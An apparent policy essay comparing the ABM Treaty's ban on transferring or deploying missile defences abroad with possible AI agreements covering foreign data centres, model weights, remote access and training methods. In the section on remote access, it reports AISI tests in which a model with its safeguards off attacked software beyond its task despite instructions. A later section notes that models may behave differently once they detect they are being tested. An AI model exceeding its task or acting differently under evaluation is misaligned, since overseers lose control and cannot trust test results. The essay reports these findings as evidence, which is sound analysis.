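George W. Bush took office in January 2001 wanting a larger defence than Clinton had planned, but his officials disagreed about how to deal with the treaty. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, preferred small amendments. John Rood, who worked on the issue at the White House, argued against such amendments, according to his later remarks in *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* (Haislmaier and Holmes, 2013).

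In a paper for Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, Rood looked for the fewest words in the treaty that would need to change. Article I would have to permit a national defence instead of prohibiting one, and Article IX would have to permit transfers to other countries and deployment abroad. He concluded that a few small edits would reverse the treaty's meaning, and by his account this persuaded Rice that amendment was unworkable.

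Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

### The upgrades after 2002

In December 2002, six months after the treaty ended, the United States asked Britain and Denmark for permission to upgrade the radars. The timing suggests that Article IX had been an obstacle. But Bush also ordered the deployment of a national missile defence that month, and the requests may have followed from his order instead.

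Britain agreed in February 2003. Denmark took much longer, mainly because it had promised to decide together with Greenland. According to *Greenland, Denmark and the Debate on Missile Defense* (Kristensen 2004), the radar gave Greenlandic politicians a chance to seek more control over their own security. They reminded the Danish government that it had forced the inhabitants of the Thule area to move in 1953, and had secretly allowed American nuclear weapons on the island while publicly denying it. They wanted the United States and Denmark to renegotiate the 1951 agreement under which American forces used the base.

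The New Statesman (2003) reported that some Greenlanders also feared an upgrade would make the island a target. The Danish government replied that a country with only a few missiles would not waste one on Thule.

On 27 May 2004 the Danish Parliament approved the upgrade by 101 votes to 0, with 10 abstaining and 68 absent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Greenland Radar Cleared for U.S. Missile Defense*. The three governments signed an agreement in Greenland on 6 August. Its text, in the Acronym Institute's *US, Denmark and Greenland* (2004), requires the United States to "consult with and inform" Denmark and Greenland before making significant changes to its operations there. Powell replied "Consult means consult" when a Greenlandic interviewer asked him whether this meant that Washington did not need permission.

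Powell described the work at Thule as "software and minor hardware changes" that the inhabitants would hardly notice. The EUobserver's *Denemarken verlengt defensie-overeenkomst met VS over Groenland* also reported a Danish assurance that the base would look the same from outside. This may have reassured Greenlanders, but the same upgrade would have been hard to police under the treaty, because satellites could detect a new radar under construction but not new software.

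### Had Article IX held the allies back?

Rood summed up the effect of Article IX by saying that "cooperation with allies was prevented." General Kadish had made a similar claim in 2002, but only about strategic defence. Rood's claim is too broad, since Israel, Germany, Italy and Japan all worked with the United States on theatre defences while the treaty was in force.

The early results of withdrawal were modest. The Pentagon briefed NATO members in July 2002, and Boeing signed agreements with three European companies to explore joint work, without naming any projects. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Steps up Missile Defense Marketing Abroad* found "few tangible results", but it was written only months after the treaty ended, and large weapons projects take years.

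The radar upgrades are the best evidence for the officials' claim. The United States had wanted them since 1999, the draft protocol treated Article IX as an obstacle, and both host countries agreed after the treaty ended. Even here, Article VI(a) was also an obstacle, because it would have banned the conversions anywhere, including in California.

The X-band radars planned for Greenland and Britain show the limits of that evidence. The treaty no longer prevented the United States from building them after 2002, but it still did not do so. It put a large X-band radar on a floating platform and smaller ones in Japan and Turkey. Rood said that the treaty would have prohibited these too. He was probably right about Japan, where a radar can track North Korean missiles on their way to the United States. His claim is more doubtful for Turkey, because the radar's main task there is to help defend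 Europe against shorter-range Iranian missiles, and the treaty allowed theatre defences.

In 2007 the Bush administration proposed putting ten interceptors in Poland and a tracking radar in the Czech Republic to stop long-range missiles from Iran. Article IX would clearly have banned this. The radar was unpopular with Czech voters, and in 2009 President Barack Obama cancelled the plan in favour of smaller interceptors that he said would be ready sooner and cost less.

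Those interceptors went to Deveselu in Romania, where the site opened in 2016, and to Redzikowo in Poland, where construction problems delayed the opening until 2024. Washington would have called both sites theatre defences. The Polish site can fire the SM-3 Block IIA, which the United States and Japan developed from their joint research of 1999. In November 2020 an American ship used one to destroy a target representing an intercontinental missile. That test would have broken Article V of the ABM Treaty, because the interceptor was sea-based. It would also have made every Block IIA an ABM interceptor, so Article IX would have banned stationing them in Poland or delivering them to Japan.

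The Pentagon planned to base a more ambitious version, the Block IIB, in Europe to defend against intercontinental missiles. In his remarks, Rood cited it as something the end of the treaty had made possible. The Pentagon dropped it in March 2013 because of delays and funding cuts.

Export controls still restricted transfers of missile defences after the treaty ended. In the early 2000s Israel hoped to sell Arrow to India, but American officials objected that the sale would conflict with international rules on missile exports, and it did not go ahead. Israel also needed American approval to sell Germany Arrow 3, a later interceptor that works above the atmosphere, because the United States had helped to develop it. It received that approval in 2023. In June 2025 the two governments were preparing for delivery, according to the Israeli Ministry of Defense's *Major Milestone Achieved in the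 Arrow 3 Missile Defense System Deal* (2025), which called the sale the largest defence export agreement in Israel's history.

The United States could veto Israel's sale of Arrow 3 under the terms on which it had supplied technology and money. Those terms applied whether or not Arrow counted as an ABM system. Article IX would not have stopped Israel from selling it, because Israel was not a party to the treaty.

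Most projects that Article IX would have banned would also have violated another article of the treaty. The main exception was the sale to an ally of a fixed, land-based system like the one at Grand Forks. No ally is known to have bought one since 2002. Such a system is expensive, and most allies worry more about shorter-range missiles or rely on American nuclear weapons to deter long-range attack. Article IX therefore seems to have held back some American deployments on allied soil but blocked few purchases that allies wanted to make.

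### The two radars in 2025 and 2026

Both radars now serve missile defence as well as early warning. The upgrade at Fylingdales dates from 2007. The Royal Air Force commands the station, the United States pays for the radar, and the two countries share the data. In 2018 the British government said that ten American contractors and fewer than five American military personnel worked there. Thule, which the United States renamed Pituffik Space Base in 2023, remains an American base.

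In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a much larger missile defence, later named Golden Dome. It is to include interceptors in space and to protect the United States against Russia and China as well as smaller powers. In 2000 American negotiators had assured Russia that the radars would support a system too small to threaten Russia's deterrent, but American policy is no longer limited to such a system. Early public accounts gave no exact role for either radar, but both belong to the existing warning and tracking network that the new system is to build on.

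In January 2026 Trump said the United States needed to own Greenland and called the island vital to Golden Dome. Denmark and Greenland refused to give up sovereignty. Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed him. On 21 January, after talks with Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, he withdrew the threat and announced the outline of an agreement on Arctic security.

The United States can use the radar without owning Greenland. The 1951 agreement gives American forces wide rights at the base, and the 2004 agreement requires them only to consult before changing the base significantly. Bases elsewhere on the island would need a further agreement with Denmark.

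Ownership of Greenland would have mattered more under the ABM Treaty. If Greenland had become American territory, the radar there would no longer have been abroad, and Article IX would not have applied to it. The bans on national missile defences and on converting warning radars would still have applied.

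## AI capabilities hosted by allies

By late 2026 American companies were building large computing sites abroad, and a British government agency was testing American artificial intelligence (AI) models with their safeguards off. No treaty limited either activity. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI, each could respect its own limits while the restricted capability grew in an allied country. Article IX dealt with the same problem in 1972.

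The US and China had begun to talk about AI, though not about limits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that new talks would be held by November. On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Any account of how a rule like Article IX would apply to AI is therefore an inference from the article's wording and history.

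An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers a developer produces by training it on large amounts of data with specialised chips. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A party to an AI agreement could put a computing site in an ally's territory, give the ally a model's weights, let it use a model remotely or teach it how to train models.

| Arrangement | Nearest rule of 1972 | Where the match fails |
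|---|---|---|
| A party's computing site on allied soil | Ban on deployment abroad | The owner, the operator and the user may be different |
| Weights held by an ally | Ban on transfer | The supplier keeps its own copy, and the ally can make more |
| Remote access for an ally | None | The ally gets the use of the item without the item |
| Training methods shared with an ally | Ban on blueprints | The same methods serve permitted and forbidden models |

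### A computing site on allied soil

The largest American-backed project of this kind is in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a close partner of the United States but not a treaty ally. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus under an agreement between the two governments. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42, an Emirati AI company, is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, but in late October it was unclear how far the work had progressed, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). In September 2025, American companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI also announced plans for large sites in Britain.

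Article IX assumed that the government deploying a launcher abroad also owned and commanded it. At Stargate UAE, these roles are separate. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, which leads the project, while American companies supply the technology. If an AI agreement were based only on who owned the building, the United States could say it had deployed nothing there. A rule based on who uses the chips would be harder to avoid.

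The United States adopted a rule of that type in November 2026, for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data centre or across several that work together.

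This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a limit on speed alone would depend on which length the manufacturer chose to quote. The ABM negotiators had a similar reason for multiplying a radar's power by its antenna area. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and so scores 15,824. The threshold equals about 760 H100s.

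The rule also covers chips already abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that later starts providing the restricted access needs permission, even if its hardware stays the same. This is rather like Article VI(a) of the ABM Treaty, which barred the parties from giving an existing warning radar the ability to counter strategic missiles.

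Article IX restrained the parties themselves, whereas the American rule restricts a rival and does not limit what American companies may run in Britain. Advanced chips for the UAE need licences, except in transactions that involve only approved companies.

### Weights held by an ally

Giving an ally a model's weights is the closest equivalent to a transfer. Unlike a government that sold a launcher, the government that sends the weights keeps the original, and the ally can copy them again for a third country.

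The files for a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. An agreement could require the ally to delete the files later, but nobody could be sure that it had deleted every copy.

Weights also fall between the two kinds of item that the 1972 texts separated. They are ready to use, like a finished interceptor, provided the ally has chips, but they are also information that is very easy to copy, like a blueprint. The United States at first treated them more like a blueprint. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models and placed them in the legal category for technology, which also includes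 designs.

The government never enforced that control, and the rule of November 2026 removed it, as Holland & Knight note. Other export restrictions may still apply to a particular shipment of weights. But by the end of 2026 the United States had detailed rules on AI chips and no dedicated control on weights. Chips are comparable here to ABM radars and launchers, and weights to the designs for them.

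### Remote access for an ally

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has used American models with fewer restrictions than the public versions. In September 2026 it reported on pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the cyber classifiers, the filters that block harmful requests, turned off. In a simulation, the model attacked software outside the scope of its task and completed the attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent.

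AISI published a second set of results in December, on GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models, again tested without safeguards, broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no security staff and lacked some standard protections, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Real companies might therefore be harder targets. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

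Neither Help Net Security article mentions OpenAI giving AISI the weights. The agency probably sent its requests to OpenAI's computers, in which case nothing resembling an ABM component went to Britain. The closest case under the ABM Treaty was the satellite warning that the United States gave Israel for its Arrow interceptors, which was not a transfer because Israel received only information. But Israel still needed interceptors to act on a warning, whereas a government that can send unrestricted requests to an AI model gets most of what the model can do.

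In June 2026 the United States briefly treated this kind of use as an export. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, another American developer, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered citizens of allied countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it turned both models off for everyone. It announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

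The order was legally doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued. On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it ended the order, according to Digital Policy Alert.

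Lawyers were already arguing over whether letting someone use a model counts as transferring it. Article IX does not settle that question, because in 1972 a government could hardly let an ally use a missile defence without putting equipment where it would protect that ally.

### Training methods shared with an ally

Training methods are the closest match to the blueprints in Agreed Statement G. They include the model's internal structure, the selection of its data and the procedure for adjusting its weights. Written instructions for training a forbidden model would be "specially worked out" for making a restricted item, so a similar clause in an AI agreement would cover them.

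Most methods are less specific, and a technique that makes a small, permitted model learn faster will often do the same for a large, forbidden one. Under a test like Statement G's, a developer could develop the technique on a permitted model and share it lawfully. The SDI engineers could likewise have developed a telescope mirror and shared it, but a mirror designed for an observatory was unlikely to work unchanged in a laser weapon.

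Sharing a method can also have the same effect as sending chips. If a new method halves the computing needed to reach a given performance, an ally that learns it can do as much as if it had doubled its chips. This gain would not count towards a cap on computing. An agreement could also restrict research, but that would affect published science and people who change jobs, neither of which Statement G affected.

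### A draft that tries to leave nobody outside

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, has published a draft treaty with commentary. The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

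Under the draft's first article, only parties may own or operate AI chips and chip-making facilities that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and non-parties "are denied such access". Each party must also prevent forbidden development "within their borders and jurisdictions", and must help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop it in other states.

Scher and colleagues compare this article with Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They say their own commitment is stronger because even one superintelligence, built anywhere, would be too many. The NPT article restricts transfer and control but not deployment abroad, so the United States has been able to keep nuclear weapons in allied countries under American custody. Article IX banned both the transfer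 of missile defences and their deployment abroad. An AI agreement modelled on the NPT could allow an American computing site in Britain as long as Britain did not gain control of what ran there.

The MIRI draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations in total, and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It also bans groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The limit is this low because of the time a run would take. Working at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they would need four years to complete a run of 10²⁴. The 760 H100s of the American export threshold could finish it in a month. The American rule would therefore let a Chinese company rent enough computing power, without a licence, for a run that the MIRI draft bans. A negotiator could not simply adopt the American limit, which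 serves a different aim.

The draft agreement would either make host states parties or deny them chips. The 1997 memorandum took the first approach and would have made Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine parties to the ABM Treaty alongside Russia and the United States. All five governments signed it, but it never took effect because the United States did not ratify it. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could bring in nearly every other state by offering access to permitted AI and imposing sanctions where necessary. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

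### Case one: a capped developer trains abroad

Suppose an agreement caps the computing power each party may use to train AI. An American developer reaches its share of the cap, then rents chips in Abu Dhabi for one more training run.

This case resembles the earlier example of a hundred launchers on an ally's soil. If the cap covers only training on American territory, the training run falls outside it. If the cap covers training by American companies anywhere, the run breaches it, and the agreement does not need a separate ban on foreign sites. The 1997 memorandum took the second approach by making each successor state responsible for its own activities at home and abroad.

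The developer could try to avoid this by having an Emirati company carry out the run and then licensing the result. Under the ABM Treaty, an ally's own missile defence was lawful if the ally built it without American hardware or plans. The Emirati company would be using American chips, so a ban on supplying them for such runs would close most of this loophole. An AI agreement would also benefit from a clause like the Pentagon's promise not to ask its SDI partners to do what the treaty forbade the United States to do.

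The case therefore counts as deployment, and negotiators could write a rule for it fairly easily. Enforcing the rule would require knowing who was using the chips. One way to find out is to make exporters obtain information on how a foreign data centre checks its customers, as the new American export rule does. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough, the American government presumes that the exporter knew about any forbidden use. China would have to decide whether to trust records that American companies had collected.

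### Case two: an ally stores weights it cannot run

In this case an American developer keeps encrypted weights at an allied data centre. The chips there can decrypt them only after a computer in the United States has checked the software and sent a key. The ally's engineers could copy the files, but the copies would be useless to them.

This looks like deployment as long as the developer controls the key. Giving the ally the key would make it a transfer. The ABM Treaty counted launchers in mothballs, so a model would not have been exempt just because it was not running. The sealed electronics in the Patriot missiles for Germany are a weaker parallel, because German soldiers could have fired the missiles without opening the boxes.

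China might object that the United States could send the key in a single message, with no warning, whereas a new ABM radar took years to build. But a ban on storing the weights abroad would gain China very little time, because the United States could send them in about a quarter of an hour. The ban would also disrupt companies' ordinary practice of storing copies of models near their customers.

An agreement would work better if it restricted the chips on which an ally could run model weights. It could allow encrypted weights at monitored sites and treat giving the ally the key as a transfer. The key would be much less useful to an ally that had no large group of unmonitored chips.

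### Case three: an ally's agencies use a limited model

Suppose the agreement restricts a model with strong cyber capabilities, and a British agency uses the model while it runs on computers in the United States. Under the wording of Article IX, this is neither deployment abroad nor transfer to another state.

Arguably, it should be treated as a transfer anyway. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design of AISI's simulated network, is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. If GCHQ could use the same unrestricted model for its own operations, it would matter little to China that the weights were still in America. Limiting how much GCHQ used the model would not help much, because breaking into the simulated network cost less than $200.

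The better argument is that the supplier keeps control. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day it received the government's order, which it could not have done if foreign customers had held the weights. The supplier can also record every request. This control is incomplete because the ally keeps whatever the model has already produced, including any attack software, and could train its own model on the answers.

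An agreement should probably exempt remote use from its ban on transfer and count the computing towards the supplier's total. It could ban particular uses separately. It should also expressly exempt testing, because AISI's work gives other governments information about dangerous behaviour that the developer might have missed. Washington and Beijing already plan to exchange testing methods, so both may accept this exemption. START's exemption for existing cooperation, which protected American missile sales to Britain, is a precedent for the wording.

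### Case four: new chips in an old building

The last case is the closest to Thule. An allied site has 100,000 H100s when the agreement enters into force. The owner later replaces them with chips that are five times as fast and run in the same building on the same power supply.

Suppose the owner of an existing site upgrades it from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 500,000. If the agreement limits only sites built "in the future", the owner can call this modernisation, as the United States did when it replaced its radar dishes in Greenland with a phased array. A limit on total computing power would count the increase regardless of the building's age. The ABM Treaty had a similar measure for radars, but Agreed Statement F exempted early-warning radars permitted by Article VI from the limit, so the two governments argued over the exemption.

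An AI agreement could avoid that argument by giving old sites a deadline instead of permanent protection. The American export rule, for example, gives data centres 90 days to obtain a licence to continue existing services to Chinese companies. The MIRI draft would also bring existing chips under monitoring.

However, a better definition would not make the change visible. The construction of Thule's new radar was visible by satellite, but the later software upgrade left the base looking the same from outside. Replacing chips is more like the software upgrade. Shipping records could show that new chips had arrived, but inspectors would have to confirm what was in the building.

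### Can the parties recognise what they have limited?

The argument for copying Article IX assumes that the parties can recognise the item being limited, that its location affects what it can do, that the parties can see when it is transferred, and that they can hold the host to a commitment.

The first premise holds well for chips. An inspector can count them and look up their speed without having to judge their purpose, which the two superpowers had to do with radars. Training runs are harder to check because an inspector has to find out what the chips have been doing. The MIRI draft avoids some of the old arguments about purpose by presuming that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. If the ABM Treaty had included a similar presumption, the Soviet Union would not have needed to show what the radar at Thule was for.

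The premise is weakest for capability. Nobody can safely test whether a model could destroy humanity, and the amount of computing used to train it is only a rough guide. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both above their limit. The developers have already published both models' weights, so a ban on transfer could not recover them. Improved methods will also make future models below the limit more capable than today's.

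Tests of the finished model may also be an unreliable guide. AISI's results show a large difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but AISI said the main limitation of its September tests was that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. The ABM negotiators had trouble defining a test "in an ABM mode", but they did not face this problem, because a radar performed the same whether or not anyone was evaluating it.

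### Does it matter where the computers are?

A radar in Greenland can detect missiles that a radar in Kansas cannot, and an interceptor can defend only the area within its reach. This physical reason for restricting foreign deployment in 1972 mostly does not apply to AI models, because a model trained in Abu Dhabi works equally well in Washington.

Foreign sites still matter because they add capacity. The National reports that American data centres can wait years for electricity, and that about 2,300 gigawatts of projects are waiting for grid connections. At full load, the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE would use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, nearly three times what all the UAE's data centres used in 2025. For some years, sites abroad could let American companies do more training than they could at home. This extra capacity is a reason to count foreign computing towards a party's total, but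 not to ban it.

A host government could also seize an American-run site in a crisis, turning a deployment into a transfer without American consent. A host could have seized missile launchers too, but they would have been of little use without their crews and radar data. A data centre with weights already on its chips might be useful immediately, unless the developer could cut off access to the decryption key.

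The sites are also vulnerable to attack. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026. The Emirati authorities have since considered replacing the single campus with a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so dispersal may reduce performance.

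### Can anyone see a transfer?

The strongest objection to the analogy is that weights can cross a border undetected. Satellites could not detect the transfer of ABM blueprints either, but the recipient would still have needed years to build a radar from them. A recipient of weights could use them as soon as it had enough chips.

Supporters of an agreement can reply that weights have limited use without chips, and that large computing sites are visible. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi covers 26 square kilometres. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces published a map that they said showed the site of Stargate UAE, and two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. If Iran could find it, China and the United States could presumably find others like it.

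This reply is right about the largest sites, but small ones are much harder to find. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. At the American threshold of 760 chips, a site would need about a megawatt, which an ordinary industrial building can draw. At the MIRI draft's limit of 16, it would need about 22 kilowatts, as much as a powerful home car charger. Those 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the trillion-weight model described earlier. An ally with a secret copy could therefore run it on equipment that no satellite would notice, though only for a few users at a time.

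Satellite images of a large site also do not show what its chips are doing. A 200-megawatt site filled with H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about four hours at half speed, and it would look the same from orbit as if it had spent those hours answering customers' questions. The UAE is considering putting sites underground to protect them from missiles. This would make them harder to monitor, although their power lines and cooling equipment would still give some indication of their size.

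For these reasons, the draft by Scher and colleagues supplements satellites with intelligence gathering, supply-chain records, electricity data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. It also gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips at first, but Scher and colleagues hope to replace some of this monitoring with tamper-resistant devices on the chips. A working system of this kind could enforce limits on deployment and large training runs, but it would give much less assurance that nobody had copied a model's weights.

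### Can the host be held to anything?

The ABM Treaty imposed no duties on the hosts. Denmark set its own conditions for the use of Thule, while Britain said that interpreting the treaty was a matter for the parties.

The United States has more influence over today's hosts because they need its chips. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for access to the chips. The November export rule warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips. Washington could use this influence to make a host accept the limits of an AI agreement.

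But these promises are to the United States, which can waive them. China would have no right to complain if the UAE let an American developer exceed its cap, and Washington might have little interest in enforcing the cap against its own company. China also has less influence over countries that host American developers. The United States would face the same problem if China built computing sites in friendly countries.

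Making every important host a party would solve this more completely, because each would owe its duties to both sides. If too few were willing to join, the United States and China could ask each host for a separate agreement on inspections. Russia and Latvia did something similar at Skrunda, where OSCE inspectors checked both the Russian operators and the Latvian host until the radar closed. AI sites would be harder to inspect than Skrunda, which was a single radar that both governments had already agreed to shut down. Inspectors at an AI site would have to watch thousands of chips that their owners wanted to keep using, and the work on those chips might contain commercial or military secrets.
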